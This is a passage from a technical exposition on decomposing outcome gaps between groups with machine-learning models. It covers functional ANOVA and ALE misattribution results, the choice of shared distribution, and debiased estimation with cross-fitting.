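The computation has three steps. First, the analyst collects a sample of covariate values and the model's predictions for them. Second, the analyst trains another model, with a separate small neural network for each term, to reproduce those predictions. Third, the analyst adjusts the fitted terms level by level, from the highest-order interactions down to the main effects. At each level, the analyst moves any part that lower-order terms can express into those terms. The second model should fit as closely as possible, and overfitting is not a concern because the first model's predictions contain no noise. With many covariates there are too many terms to fit, so the analyst picks those of interest and puts the rest into one remainder.

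Köhler and colleagues applied this to a random forest that uses climate, land use and terrain to predict the biological condition of streams in the Chesapeake Bay watershed on a scale from 0 to 100. The main effects accounted for 90.8% of the variance in the forest's predictions, so a set of curves describes most of what the forest does. That percentage does not measure how well the forest predicts stream condition, because the decomposition does not use the outcome. Schmid cautions that the terms can be usefully interpreted only if the original model predicts well.

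## Combining functional decompositions with the gap in means, and how this misattributes differences

The terms of a functional decomposition add up to the fitted function, much as slopes times covariates add up to a linear prediction. An analyst who wants a detailed decomposition based on a random forest or a neural network could therefore decompose f_H and f_K separately and compare them term by term. Quintero and colleagues turned this idea into a general method in a 2024 workshop paper and a longer 2025 version. They found that the method gives wrong answers in very simple cases if the terms come from functional ANOVA or accumulated local effects (ALE).

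### From slopes to functions

In the linear decomposition with K as the reference group, covariate j contributes (b_Kj − b_Hj) × m_Hj to the unexplained part. This is the average of b_Kj x_j over H's members, minus the average of b_Hj x_j over the same people. Both b_Kj x_j and b_Hj x_j are functions of one covariate, so other functions can replace them.

Write g_KS for the term that belongs to a set of covariates S when the analyst decomposes f_K using K's covariate distribution. Write g_HS for the corresponding term when the analyst decomposes f_H using H's. The set can contain one covariate, several, or none, in which case the term is the constant. The method then has two kinds of contribution:

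Unexplained, for each set S = E_H[g_KS(X)] − E_H[g_HS(X)]

Explained, for each covariate j = E_j[f_K(X)] − E_(j−1)[f_K(X)]

In the first line, both averages are over H's members, and only the term of the function changes. In the second line, the function is always f_K, and the population changes. E_j is an average over a mixed population in which the covariates after j have the same joint distribution as in H, and the first j follow K's distribution among people with those values of the later covariates. E_0 is therefore the same as E_H, and E_d, where d is the number of covariates, is the same as E_K.

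The contributions add up to the gap. Each decomposition's terms sum to the function it decomposes, so the unexplained contributions sum to E_H[f_K(X)] − E_H[f_H(X)]. In the explained contributions, each intermediate average appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so these contributions sum to E_K[f_K(X)] − E_H[f_K(X)]. Adding the two sums cancels E_H[f_K(X)] and leaves the gap, E_K[f_K(X)] − E_H[f_H(X)]. This is the two-part identity with K as the reference group.

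The formulas work with any functional decomposition whose terms add up to the function. Two covariates give four unexplained contributions and two explained ones, while ten covariates give 1,024 unexplained contributions and ten explained ones. An analyst would probably report only the main effects and perhaps some of the pairwise interactions.

### The order of the swaps

The formulas also fix the order of the switches. All the terms of the function switch first, while everyone still has H's covariates, and then the covariates switch one at a time. Quintero and colleagues see no general reason to prefer this order and mention averaging over all possible orders, but they prove their results for a fixed order.

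The function's terms can switch in any order among themselves without changing their contributions, because each contribution is a separate average over the same people. But the order in which the covariates switch can change their contributions a lot, even in an additive model. In the union example from the section on reweighting, 25% of H and 16% of K are union members, because a smaller share of K works in manufacturing, where unions are more common. Suppose members earn 10 more than other workers and industry has no effect of its own. The gap in mean pay is then −0.9.

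If the method switches membership first, membership contributes nothing, because each industry has the same membership rate in both groups. Industry then contributes the whole −0.9, since moving people out of manufacturing lowers the number of members. If the method switches industry first, it changes the industry mix among members and among non-members, which has no effect on pay, so industry contributes nothing and membership contributes the whole −0.9. An additive model rules out order dependence only if switching one covariate leaves the distributions of the others unchanged, which this method does not do when covariates are related.

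Quintero and colleagues (2026) see this as a weakness of their own method, because an analyst who uses it has to justify a whole sequence of swaps instead of just a reference group. They also suspect that conclusions may not be robust to the choice of sequence.

### A test with a known answer

Suppose both groups have the same conditional expectation, f_H = f_K = f, so the whole gap comes from the covariates. Quintero and colleagues argue that any reasonable method should then set every unexplained contribution to zero. They say a functional decomposition misattributes if it gives a non-zero unexplained contribution for some function f, some pair of covariate distributions and some set S.

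The matching requirement for the explained part is that no covariate should contribute to it if the groups have the same covariate distribution. The formulas always meet this requirement, because every mixed population is then identical to H.

The linear KOB decomposition passes the test whenever its assumption of linearity holds. If the two groups have identical lines, the intercepts and slopes are the same, so every unexplained term is zero. The choice of zero point doesn't matter either, because it affects the result only when the slopes differ. The test is therefore not demanding, since it only requires a more flexible method to do what the 1973 method already does.

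Functional ANOVA and ALE can misattribute differences because their terms depend on the covariate distribution as well as on the function. Even if f_H and f_K are identical, g_HS and g_KS can differ, and the formula counts any difference between their averages as unexplained.

### A sum of two covariates

Quintero and colleagues give one counterexample for each method. In both counterexamples, the analyst knows f exactly, so neither sampling error nor a poorly fitted model affects the result.

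The example for functional ANOVA uses f = x1 + x2, with independent covariates that both have a mean of 0 in H. In K, the mean of x2 is also 0, but the mean of x1 is different, say 2. The gap is therefore 2, and all of it comes from x1.

Because the covariates are independent, the Hoeffding-Sobol recursion gives the terms. The constant is the group's mean outcome, and each main effect is the covariate minus its mean in that group. The last column of the table shows the difference between the two versions of each term, each averaged over H's members.

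| Term | Using H's covariates | Using K's covariates | Unexplained contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 0 | 2 | 2 − 0 = +2 |
| x1 | x1 | x1 − 2 | (0 − 2) − 0 = −2 |
| x2 | x2 | x2 | 0 − 0 = 0 |
| Interaction | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The explained part is correct, with +2 for x1 and 0 for x2. But the unexplained part, which should contain only zeros, has −2 for x1 and +2 for the constant.

This could mislead the mayor in one of Quintero and colleagues' motivating examples, who compares the incomes of people who completed similar job-training programs in two cities to learn whether to change the program or whom it recruits. Suppose that identical people earn the same income in both cities, that x1 is work experience, that each year of it adds 1 to income, and that graduates in City K have two more years of it on average. The mayor of City K would wrongly conclude from the table that local employers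 reward experience less than employers in City H do, and that they make up for it by paying everyone 2 more.

The function in this example is linear in each covariate, the case the original KOB decomposition was designed for. A linear regression on the same data would give the correct answer for every term.

### A product of two covariates

The example for ALE is f = x1 × x2. The covariates are again independent and normally distributed, with a standard deviation of 1. In H, x1 has a mean of 1 and x2 a mean of 0. In K, x1 has a mean of 0 and x2 has a non-zero mean, here 2. The mean outcome is 1 × 0 = 0 in H and 0 × 2 = 0 in K, so there is no gap.

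ALE computes main effects from average local slopes. When x1 rises by one unit, f rises by x2, which averages 0 in H and 2 in K, so the main effect of x1 is 0 in H's decomposition and 2 × x1 in K's. The local slope for x2 is x1, which averages 1 in H and 0 in K, so the main effect of x2 is x2 in H's decomposition and 0 in K's.

Quintero and colleagues consider only the main effects, since one non-zero contribution is enough to fail the test. The remaining terms follow from Apley's definitions, where the constant is the mean of f and the term for the full set of covariates is what remains of f after subtracting the terms for all smaller sets.

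| Term | Using H's covariates | Using K's covariates | Unexplained contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| x1 | 0 | 2 × x1 | 2 × 1 − 0 = +2 |
| x2 | x2 | 0 | 0 − 0 = 0 |
| Interaction | (x1 − 1) × x2 | x1 × (x2 − 2) | 1 × (0 − 2) − 0 = −2 |

The groups have the same function and the same mean outcome, yet the method attributes a 2-unit advantage for K to x1 and an offsetting 2-unit disadvantage to the interaction between x1 and x2.

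Functional ANOVA and ALE give the same terms in both examples, because the covariates are independent within each group. Each method therefore fails on both functions.

Averaging over orders would not correct the misattribution in either example. In the sum, K's version of the x1 term is 2 lower than H's for every person, so the contribution is −2 in every order. In the product, K's version exceeds H's by 2 × x1, which averages 2 before the distribution of x1 switches and 0 afterwards. Each case occurs in half of all orders, so the average contribution is 1 instead of 2, but the correct value is 0.

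### Why the errors cancel

The unexplained contributions add up to zero in both tables, as they do whenever the groups share f. H's terms and K's terms then both add up to f for every person, so the unexplained contributions sum to E_H[f(X)] − E_H[f(X)] = 0. The aggregate decomposition is therefore always right, and the error is only in how it is divided among sets of covariates.

The method therefore succeeds only in part. In the squared-covariate example, where Y = X² in both groups, linear regression put the whole gap of 1.5 in the unexplained part. Fitting a model that can represent X² and decomposing it with functional ANOVA correctly gives an explained part of 1.5 and an unexplained part of 0. But that 0 is the sum of +1.5 for the constant and −1.5 for the covariate, when both should be 0. Checking that the parts add up to the gap would not reveal this error.

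We can see where the errors come from by looking at the constants. Both functional ANOVA and ALE set the constant to the group's mean outcome. The constant therefore contributes K's mean minus H's mean to the unexplained part, which is the entire gap, whatever caused it. The unexplained part then has the right total only if the contributions of all the other terms sum to the negative of the explained part.

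Earnings, calculated as hours times hourly pay, are a less artificial example than a product of variables with means of zero. In the earlier version of this example, mean hours and mean pay were both 1 in H, and were 2 and 3 in K, and the whole gap of 5 was explained. Functional ANOVA gives an unexplained contribution of +5 to the constant, −3 to hours, −4 to pay and +2 to their interaction. The last three sum to −5, so an analyst would conclude that people in K get less out of both their hours and their hourly pay than people in H, although everyone's earnings follow the same rule.

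The zero-point problem of the linear detailed decomposition reappears here in a worse form. The linear decomposition uses the same zero point for a covariate in both groups, but functional ANOVA and ALE measure the covariate from each group's own average. The comparison between the two groups' functions therefore includes the distance between the averages, which belongs to the explained part. Two decades earlier, Yun had rejected the equivalent method for categorical covariates, which weights by each group's own shares.

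### The exact condition for functional ANOVA

Two examples cannot show how common the problem is, so Quintero and colleagues also prove three theorems about functional ANOVA. The first gives the exact condition for avoiding misattribution. When the groups share f, the unexplained contribution of a non-empty set S is zero if and only if

E_H[g_KS(X)] = 0.

In words, the term calculated from K's covariates must average zero over H's members. This is because every term of a functional ANOVA except the constant averages zero over the distribution used to calculate it, so E_H[g_HS(X)] = 0 and the formula for the unexplained contribution reduces to E_H[g_KS(X)]. In the sum example, this is the average of x1 − 2 over H, which is −2.

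Quintero and colleagues state the theorem only for functional ANOVA, but Apley centres the ALE terms in the same way, so the argument also applies to them. In the product example, 2 × x1 averages 2 over H, and x1 × (x2 − 2) averages −2, as in the table.

The step that removes g_HS does not require the groups to have the same conditional expectation. Even when f_H and f_K differ, the unexplained contribution of any non-empty set is E_H[g_KS(X)]. This contribution should measure the difference between f_H and f_K, but it does not depend on f_H.

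In the schooling example from the first section, a year of schooling is worth 2 in H and 3 in K, and mean schooling is 12 years in H and 14 in K. The main effect in K is 3 × (schooling − 14), which averages −6 over H's members. Functional ANOVA therefore assigns unexplained contributions of −6 to schooling and +12 to the constant, for a correct total of 6. K has the higher return to schooling, but the negative sign suggests the opposite. If H's return were 0 or 10 instead of 2 and its mean income stayed the same, schooling's contribution would still be −6.

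The formula can also miss a real difference in a covariate's effect. If the groups have identical covariate distributions, every K term averages zero over H, so the constant accounts for the whole unexplained part and no covariate contributes to it, however much the functions differ. For example, if two hospitals treated identical patients and one was better at treating severe cases, severity would receive a contribution of zero. A health department could not use this result to find out which patients benefit. Measuring everything from the average patient is still a defensible convention, and it has the same effect in the linear decomposition.

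### Additive functions

The second theorem asks how restrictive the condition is for functions without interactions. Let

f(x) = Σ a_m × b_m(x_m),

where each a_m is a non-zero number and each b_m is a function of one covariate. Quintero and colleagues call such functions affine, but the b_m may be curved, so the theorem covers any additive function. The covariates must be independent. Functional ANOVA then avoids misattribution for every non-empty set if and only if, for every covariate,

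E_H[b_m(X_m)] = E_K[b_m(X_m)].

For the proof, independence allows them to use the recursion again. It gives each covariate the main effect a_m × (b_m(x_m) − E_K[b_m(X_m)]) in K's decomposition, and all interactions are zero. Averaging the main effect over H gives

a_m × (E_H[b_m(X_m)] − E_K[b_m(X_m)]),

which is zero only if the two averages are equal.

Quintero and colleagues consider this condition fairly restrictive, since two cities are unlikely to have exactly the same proportion of workers with a high-school diploma. It is even more restrictive than this suggests, because with an additive function and independent covariates, the expression above is exactly minus the covariate's explained contribution. Misattribution therefore affects every covariate that contributes to the gap, giving it an unexplained contribution of the same size as its explained one but with the opposite sign. Adding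 the two would give zero for every covariate, as if none of them mattered.

If b_m is a straight line, the groups only need to have the same mean to avoid misattribution. If it is curved, other features of the distribution also matter. In an earlier example, mean schooling was the same in both groups, but its spread was wider in K. There would be no misattribution if income were a linear function of schooling. But income in that example was schooling squared divided by four, so the wider spread produces a gap of 1, and the functional ANOVA terms are +1 for the constant and −1 for schooling.

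When a model has a single curve per covariate, its detailed decomposition is correct only if the population meets one condition per covariate. Quintero and colleagues expect, but have not proved, that models with several curves per covariate, or with correlated covariates, require more conditions. If they are right, making the outcome model more flexible would narrow the range of populations for which its detailed decomposition is correct.

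### Functions without restrictions

The third theorem shows that, for two fixed covariate distributions, functional ANOVA can avoid misattribution for every function f and every non-empty set S only if the distributions are identical. The theorem assumes that every covariate profile found in H can also occur in K, which is one half of the overlap condition. Without this assumption, K's terms would have no well-defined values for some of the people in H.

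The proof uses the kind of weights that appear in reweighting. Let r(x) be the frequency of profile x in H divided by its frequency in K. An average over H is then an average over K with weights r(x). Since g_KS averages zero over K, the condition from the first theorem becomes

E_K[g_KS(X) × (r(X) − 1)] = 0.

This has to hold for the terms of every function. Any function that averages zero over K is a sum of such terms, because its functional ANOVA has no constant. So r − 1 must be orthogonal to every function that averages zero over K. Only constants have this property, and r − 1 averages zero over K, so r − 1 is zero. The ratio r is therefore 1 for every profile, and the distributions are the same.

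The theorem shows that when the distributions differ, misattribution occurs for at least one function, though not necessarily for every function. For example, it does not occur for a linear function of independent covariates if the groups have the same means, even if one group is much more spread out than the other. Quintero and colleagues note that the theorem does not identify the functions that lead to misattribution, and that knowing something about f could rule it out in some applications. They leave describing these functions for a given pair of populations to future work.

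If the groups share f but their mean outcomes differ, the constant receives an unexplained contribution equal to the gap. The unexplained contributions must sum to zero, so at least one set of covariates also receives a non-zero one. The decomposition therefore misattributes differences for every function that produces a gap. It can be correct only if f has the same mean in both groups, which leaves no gap to decompose, and the product example shows that equal means don't guarantee a correct result.

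The same argument gives a shorter proof of the third theorem. If two distributions differ, some group of profiles must be more common in one than in the other, for instance making up 30% of H and 20% of K. Let f be 1 for people with these profiles and 0 for everyone else. Its mean is 0.3 in H and 0.2 in K, and functional ANOVA misattributes this gap.

### The size of the errors

The 2025 paper presents theorems and constructed examples but analyses no data, so it gives no direct evidence of how large the errors would be in an applied study. Its results also concern fitted functions, which only approximate the true conditional expectations. If two fitted functions differ because of noise, the unexplained part will also contain errors from that noise.

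The total amount involved, however, is easy to calculate from published studies because it depends only on the aggregate decomposition. In Fairlie's study of home computers, a logit model fitted to white respondents (K) explained 15.1 points of their 30.3-point lead over black respondents (H). If we fitted a logit model to each group and applied the new method with functional ANOVA or ALE, the unexplained contributions would be +30.3 points for the constant and −15.1 points in total for income, education and the other covariates, including their interactions. These totals would be the same whether or not the two groups' models differed in the effects of income or education. How the −15.1 points were divided would depend on the method and the model for white respondents, but not on the model for black respondents.

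In an aggregate decomposition of the same data, the unexplained part is 15.2 points. The detailed decomposition would suggest, without any support from the data, that some general disadvantage greatly lowers black respondents' computer ownership and that a better return on their characteristics partly offsets this.

By 2026, Quintero and colleagues had described their earlier combination of the two approaches as having "serious issues", and knew of no other work that had used functional ANOVA or ALE in this way. In a workshop poster on the same research, *Common Functional Decompositions Can Mis-attribute Differences in Outcomes Between Populations*, Quintero, Stephenson and colleagues conjecture that misattribution arises in any additive decomposition that depends on the distribution of the covariates, not just in functional ANOVA and ALE.

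## When misattribution can be avoided, and at what cost

That conjecture is largely correct. A functional decomposition avoids misattribution for every pair of populations only if its terms do not depend on the covariate distribution. Quintero and colleagues prove this for discrete covariates in the 2025 paper, and a short argument extends the result to continuous ones. An analyst comparing two particular groups needs only to decompose both groups' functions under one shared distribution, but the detailed results then depend on the distribution chosen.

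### Discrete covariates

Suppose there are finitely many covariate profiles, such as categories of patients. A covariate distribution is then a list of probabilities, one per profile, and each term of a functional decomposition is a list of values, one per profile. For a given function f and set of covariates S, let J be the matrix whose entry in row i and column l is the rate at which the term's value at profile i changes with the probability of profile l. According to Theorem 4 of the 2025 paper, the unexplained contribution is zero for every pair of populations if and only if, for every covariate distribution, all the columns of J are identical to one another.

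If the columns are identical, every probability has the same effect on the term. Probabilities add up to 1, so raising one lowers the others by the same total, and the changes in the term cancel. Corollary 1 therefore states the condition more simply, as the requirement that the term be the same under every covariate distribution.

Suppose both hospitals have H's death rates, 2% for mild cases and 10% for severe ones. Functional ANOVA sets the constant to the mean death rate, 2 × P(mild) + 10 × P(severe). The column of J for mild cases contains only 2s and the column for severe cases only 10s, so functional ANOVA fails the condition. If the analyst instead uses mild cases as the baseline, the constant is 2 in any population and the severity term is 0 for mild cases and 8 for severe ones, so every entry of J is zero. A linear regression that omits the mild category uses this baseline.

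Quintero and colleagues prove the theorem by following the effect of very small shifts in probability, so they have to assume that the terms are twice differentiable in the probabilities and that the second derivatives are bounded. A shorter argument, which the paper does not contain, needs neither assumption. It compares two populations through a third:

1. Take any populations H and K. If there is no misattribution between them, K's version of the term and H's version have the same average over H's members.
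2. The same is true of H and any other population, L. K's version and L's version therefore have the same average over H's members.
3. H can be any population, including one in which almost everyone has the same profile. If K's and L's versions differed at that profile, their averages over such a population would differ too. They must therefore be the same at every profile.

The argument requires the test to hold for every pair of populations. A health department comparing only two hospitals could be satisfied with a method that happens to work for those two. Quintero and colleagues concede that their condition may be stricter than necessary, because real populations do not differ in every conceivable way.

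For functional ANOVA this concession does not help much. Borgonovo and colleagues call a set of distributions a "core" if a function has the same functional ANOVA terms under all of them. For instance, if the function is a product of independent covariates, all distributions with the same covariate means belong to one core. Misattribution cannot occur between two groups in the same core, but their constants are also equal, so if they share f there is no gap to explain.

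### Continuous covariates and two conjectures

With continuous covariates, one direction is immediate (Theorem 6). If a term does not depend on the covariate distribution, H's version and K's version are the same function, so their difference averages to zero over any population.

The other direction is harder, and the paper proves only part of it. By Theorem 5, if no small change to K's density leads to misattribution, then each such change shifts the term by an amount that averages zero over K's members, to a first approximation. The shift can average zero without being zero for every member, so the theorem does not show that the term stays the same. Quintero and colleagues state that stronger claim as Conjecture 2 and hope Theorem 5 will help prove it.

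The three-population argument proves the conjecture directly. The conjecture covers densities that are continuous and strictly positive on a closed and bounded set of profiles, and terms that are square-integrable, so all the averages in the argument exist. Such a density cannot put all its weight on a single profile, but it can put nearly all of it on any set of profiles with positive volume. If two versions of a term differed on such a set, one would be larger on some part of it, and a population concentrated there would give them different averages. The versions can therefore differ only on a set of zero volume, which contains nobody in any of these populations. The argument uses no derivatives, so it does not require functional ANOVA and ALE to be differentiable in the way Theorem 5 does, which the authors have yet to verify.

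Conjecture 1 returns to discrete covariates and to functional ANOVA under the data's distribution. It states that for any non-constant f, functional ANOVA meets the smoothness assumptions of Theorem 4 and misattributes for at least one pair of populations. (The sentence that introduces it in the paper appears to have lost a "not" and gives the opposite impression.)

The claim about misattribution follows from the previous section, because any non-constant f has different means in some pair of populations. The claim about smoothness cannot be right as written. The assumptions require one bound on the second derivatives that works for all functions. But when covariates interact, some of these derivatives are not zero, and doubling f doubles them, so repeated doubling eventually exceeds any bound. Corollary 1 can be proved without the bound, so this error has no important consequences.

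### One distribution for both groups

Quintero and colleagues give Hooker's 2004 version of functional ANOVA as one example of a functional decomposition that meets their condition. This version averages over a uniform distribution regardless of the population, so two groups with the same function always get the same terms.

For a single comparison, the distribution must be the same for both groups, but it need not be fixed in advance. For example, the analyst could pool the members of H and K and decompose both f_H and f_K under the pooled distribution. The 2025 paper does not discuss this option. Theorem 4 does not rule it out, because it concerns methods that decompose each group's function under that group's own distribution.

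To see why any shared distribution works, let d(x) = f_K(x) − f_H(x) be the difference between the two conditional expectations. Under a fixed distribution, the functional ANOVA terms of a difference are the differences between the terms. With K as the reference group, the unexplained contribution of a set S is therefore

E_H[d_S(X)],

where d_S is the term for S in the decomposition of d. If the groups share f, then d is zero everywhere, and so are all its terms. In the earlier example with f = x1 + x2, the mean of x1 was 0 in H and 2 in K. If the groups are the same size, the pooled mean is 1. Both groups then get a constant of 1 and main effects of x1 − 1 and x2, and the false contributions of +2 and −2 disappear. The same reasoning applies to ALE if the analyst computes both groups' terms from the pooled data.

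A shared distribution also restores a useful property of the linear decomposition. If a covariate has the same effect in both groups, it drops out of d, and every term that involves it is zero.

Pooling makes the terms harder to compute, because covariates that are independent within each group are usually dependent in the combined data. In the earnings example, mean hours and mean pay were both 1 in H, and were 2 and 3 in K. People in K tend to have more of both, so hours and pay are correlated in the pooled population. A formula from Borgonovo and colleagues gives the covariance for two groups of equal size:

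½ × (1 × 1 + 2 × 3) − 1.5 × 2 = 0.5

The Hoeffding-Sobol recursion assumes independent inputs, so with dependent inputs the analyst has to use Hooker's (2007) least-squares version instead. *Generalized Functional ANOVA* (Ferrere, Bousquet and colleagues, 2026) makes this easier by constructing an explicit set of building-block functions adapted to a given dependent distribution, which reduces the computation to estimating one coefficient per function.

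An analyst can instead decompose a function under each group's distribution separately and average the two versions of every term. Borgonovo and colleagues show that the averaged terms still add up to the function, although they are no longer orthogonal under the pooled distribution. Doing this for both f_H and f_K, with the same weights, also avoids misattribution.

### The zero point again

Passing the test does not make the detailed results unique. In the schooling example, income is 10 + 2 × schooling in H and 4 + 3 × schooling in K, so d = −6 + schooling. Let m be mean schooling under the shared distribution. Functional ANOVA then gives d a constant of −6 + m and a schooling term of schooling − m. Mean schooling in H is 12 years, so the unexplained contributions are:

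Constant = −6 + m

Schooling = 12 − m

They always add up to 6, the correct total, but m can be almost anything:

| Shared distribution | m | Constant | Schooling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone at 0 years | 0 | −6 | +12 |
| Uniform from 0 to 20 years | 10 | +4 | +2 |
| H's members | 12 | +6 | 0 |
| Both groups pooled, equal sizes | 13 | +7 | −1 |
| Both groups pooled, K three times as large | 13.5 | +7.5 | −1.5 |
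| K's members | 14 | +8 | −2 |

The first row is the ordinary linear decomposition with schooling counted from zero, and the other rows match the same decomposition with schooling counted from m. For a linear function, choosing a distribution is therefore the same as choosing a zero point. Two of the rows also show that the pooled version depends on the groups' relative sizes, so oversampling one group would change schooling's contribution unless the analyst corrected for it.

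Something similar holds for functions of any shape. *Unifying Attribution-Based Explanations Using Functional Decomposition* (2024) shows that functional ANOVA under a uniform distribution is an average of simpler decompositions, each of which measures the function from a fixed baseline drawn from that distribution. Functional ANOVA therefore uses many baselines instead of one, but the analyst still has to choose which to include and how to weight them.

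With one categorical covariate, the shared distribution is equivalent to the weights in the section on detailed decompositions. A uniform distribution reproduces Yun's normalization, and a pooled one reproduces the weighted normalization that Giesecke and Jann prefer. The same faults also remain. Suppose a quarter of the patients are severe cases at both hospitals, and K's death rate is the same as H's for mild cases and 2 points lower for severe ones. The gap is −0.5 points, all of it unexplained and due to how K treats severe cases. Under the pooled distribution, severity contributes nothing and the constant contributes −0.5. Under a uniform distribution, the constant contributes −1 and severity +0.5, because severe cases, where K does better, make up less than half of the patients. The health department could not tell from either result that the gap comes from the severe cases.

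Studies of single populations suggest that the choice of distribution can matter in practice. Borgonovo and colleagues cite work by Paleari and Confalonieri in which uncertainty about a simulation model's input distributions changed which variables were most important in 22% of cases. In Borgonovo and colleagues' own example, a standard test function of three variables, the main effect of the third variable is zero under two of the distributions they try but accounts for 26% of the output's variance under another.

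### Predictions for people who do not exist

Quintero and colleagues remark that their results are the opposite of what researchers on functional decompositions usually find. Hooker and Apley made their methods depend on the data's distribution to avoid extrapolation. But if a decomposition uses each group's own distribution, the comparison between the groups can become meaningless. Quintero and colleagues leave this tension to future work.

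The earlier example of pay, age and experience shows how much damage a uniform distribution can do. Nobody under 35 had more than 20 years of experience, and equal numbers of people were in the other three cells. Suppose that this is true of both groups and that people in the same cell earn the same in both. An analyst fits a flexible model to each group. Both models are exactly right about every person in the data, but for the empty cell H's model predicts pay of 18 and K's predicts 30. The difference function d is then 12 in the empty cell and 0 elsewhere. Averaging the terms over H's members gives:

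| Term | Uniform distribution | Pooled distribution |
|---|---|---|
| Constant | +3 | 0 |
| Age | −1 | 0 |
| Experience | −1 | 0 |
| Interaction | −1 | 0 |
| Unexplained part | 0 | 0 |

The uniform distribution gives a quarter of its weight to the empty cell. The resulting figures look just like misattribution, but they arise because the two models' predictions differ in a cell that contains no people. The pooled distribution gives that cell no weight, so all the contributions computed with it are correctly zero.

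The linear decomposition also relies on predictions far from the data, for instance when it compares the intercepts of people with no schooling. This is safer because a straight line determines the prediction everywhere, and Apley notes that extrapolation might be reliable for a simple model of the correct form. A decomposition that doesn't account for where the data are is therefore riskier with a random forest than with a linear regression.

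Pooling avoids profiles that are missing from both groups, but not those missing from only one. Suppose only K treats burn victims, and they make up 10% of the pooled patients. Decomposing f_H under the pooled distribution then requires H's death rate for burn victims, which the analyst can only guess. Raising the guess from 20% to 40% lowers the constant's contribution by 2 percentage points and raises case type's by 2. The analyst could restrict the shared distribution to profiles that occur in both groups, since any shared distribution passes the test, but the detailed results would then depend on that choice too.

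The total unexplained part is the same whatever the guess. With K as the reference group, calculating it requires only H's mean outcome and the values of f_K for H's patients.

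## Estimating the two-part split with machine learning

The aggregate decomposition requires estimating only one unobserved number, the counterfactual mean, which is E_K[f_H(X)] if H is the reference group. As with a logit model, the simplest way to estimate it with machine learning is by fitting the model to H's members, predicting the outcome of each member of K, and averaging the predictions. This requires no zero point or ordering of covariates. But a model that predicts individual outcomes well can still get the average wrong, and correcting the average requires a second model.

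### A random forest for Hungarian wages

Takács and Vincze (2019), in *Blinder-Oaxaca decomposition with recursive tree-based methods*, applied the simple approach to a 2008 survey of full-time employees in Hungary's private sector. They trained three random forests of 500 trees each, one on men, one on women and one on both together. They used 60,000 workers for training and kept the rest as test data. The forests used 14 covariates, including age, education, time with the current employer, industry and firm size. The pooled forest, which did not use workers' sex, served as the reference model instead of the men's or women's forest.

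Mean log wages were about 0.09 higher for men (group K) than for women (group H). In the test data, the explained part was −40% of the gap and the unexplained part was 144%. The explained part was negative because the pooled forest predicted higher average log wages from women's characteristics than from men's. The two parts add up to 104% of the observed gap because a forest's average prediction for a group need not equal that group's actual mean.

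In the training data, the explained part was only −20% and the unexplained part 121%. Takács and Vincze do not discuss the difference, but overfitting would produce it. A forest partly reproduces the wages it was trained on, so its predictions for the men in the training data include some of men's higher pay, even though sex is not one of its inputs. Some of the unexplained part is then counted as explained.

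The forests don't give contributions for single covariates. Takács and Vincze instead computed an unexplained amount for each worker and fitted a single decision tree to these amounts to find which kinds of worker had the largest ones. The average unexplained amount was 0.098 for women with at least a medium level of education in mining, manufacturing or electricity firms with more than 137 employees, a group that made up 14% of the total. It was 0.014 for graduates under 30 in other industries. This is close to reporting the differences between f_K and f_H directly, so it avoids the zero-point problem.

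### How regularisation biases the average

Flexible models need regularisation, which is any technique that stops them from fitting noise, such as averaging over many trees in a forest or penalising large coefficients. These techniques usually pull predictions toward the overall average. This makes each prediction slightly biased but much less erratic, which is worthwhile when the aim is to predict individual outcomes.

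Regularisation does more harm when the aim is to estimate a counterfactual mean. At hospital H, half the patients are severe cases, and 2% of mild cases and 10% of severe cases die. Suppose a regularised model pulls both rates halfway toward the hospital's average of 6%, so that it predicts 4% and 8%. Its average prediction for H's own patients is still 6%, which doesn't reveal the error. But only a quarter of K's patients are severe cases, so the average prediction for them is 0.75 × 4% + 0.25 × 8% = 5%, while the true counterfactual mean is 4%. The health department would estimate the unexplained part of the gap as −1.5 percentage points instead of −0.5.

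Statisticians call this a plug-in estimate, because the analyst plugs a fitted function into a formula meant for the true one. More data reduces the bias, but usually more slowly than it narrows the confidence interval. Flachaire and Picard (2025), in *Decomposing Inequalities using Machine Learning and Overcoming Common Support Issues*, point out that plug-in estimates based on machine learning therefore do not give valid confidence intervals. In a large sample, the interval can be narrow and still miss the true value.

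### Double machine learning

Victor Chernozhukov and colleagues published a general remedy in 2018, called double or debiased machine learning. It combines a model of the outcome with the model of group membership from reweighting. The membership model estimates the propensity score, e(x), which is the probability that someone with covariates x belongs to K, and this determines the weight a(x) that makes H's covariates match K's. With hats for estimated functions, and n_H and n_K for the sizes of the groups, the estimator of the counterfactual mean is

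(1/n_K) Σ f̂_H(X_i) + (1/n_H) Σ â(X_i) × (Y_i − f̂_H(X_i)).

The first sum, over K's members, is the plug-in estimate. The second sum, over H's members, adds up the model's prediction errors, weighted to represent people like those in K.

In the hospital example, the model's prediction is 2 points too high for mild cases and 2 points too low for severe ones. The correct weights are 1.5 for mild cases and 0.5 for severe ones, and each type makes up half of H. The correction is ½ × 1.5 × (−2) + ½ × 0.5 × 2 = −1 point, which lowers the estimate from 5% to the correct 4%.

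Quintas-Martinez, Bahadori and colleagues (2024) show in *Multiply-Robust Causal Change Attribution* that this formula gives the right answer if either the outcome model or the weights are right, a property called double robustness. If the outcome model is right, its errors average zero for every profile, so wrong weights introduce no bias. If the weights are right, the second sum removes the outcome model's bias, as it did above.

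In practice both models will be slightly wrong. The remaining bias is then

E_H[ (a(X) − â(X)) × (f̂_H(X) − f_H(X)) ],

an average of products of the two models' errors. Suppose the outcome model pulls the death rates only a tenth of the way toward 6%, and the membership model pulls the weights a tenth of the way toward 1. The plug-in estimate is off by 0.2 percentage points, but the corrected estimate is off by only 0.02. This property is called Neyman orthogonality: around the true functions, small errors in either model have no first-order effect on the estimate.

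Orthogonality matters because the models' errors can shrink more slowly than sampling error as the sample grows. Sampling error shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the sample size. Suppose each model's error shrinks in proportion to n^(−1/3). With a million people, sampling error is then of the order of 0.001 and each model's error is of the order of 0.01, so a plug-in estimate could have a bias ten times its sampling error. The bias of an orthogonal estimate depends instead on the product of the two models' errors, which is of the order of 0.0001 and small enough to ignore. The product shrinks faster than sampling error if both models' errors shrink faster than n^(−1/4), and Flachaire and Picard note that many machine-learning methods achieve this. One model can also be less accurate if the other is accurate enough to keep the product small.

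The correction would fail if the analyst computed the errors on the same people used to fit the outcome model. A model that had memorised H's outcomes would have errors of zero, so the second sum would vanish however badly the model predicted for K. Cross-fitting prevents this:

1. Divide the members of both groups at random into, say, five parts.
2. Set one part aside. With the other four, fit the outcome model to H's members and the membership model to both groups.
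3. Use these models to compute the predictions, weights and errors for the people in the part set aside.
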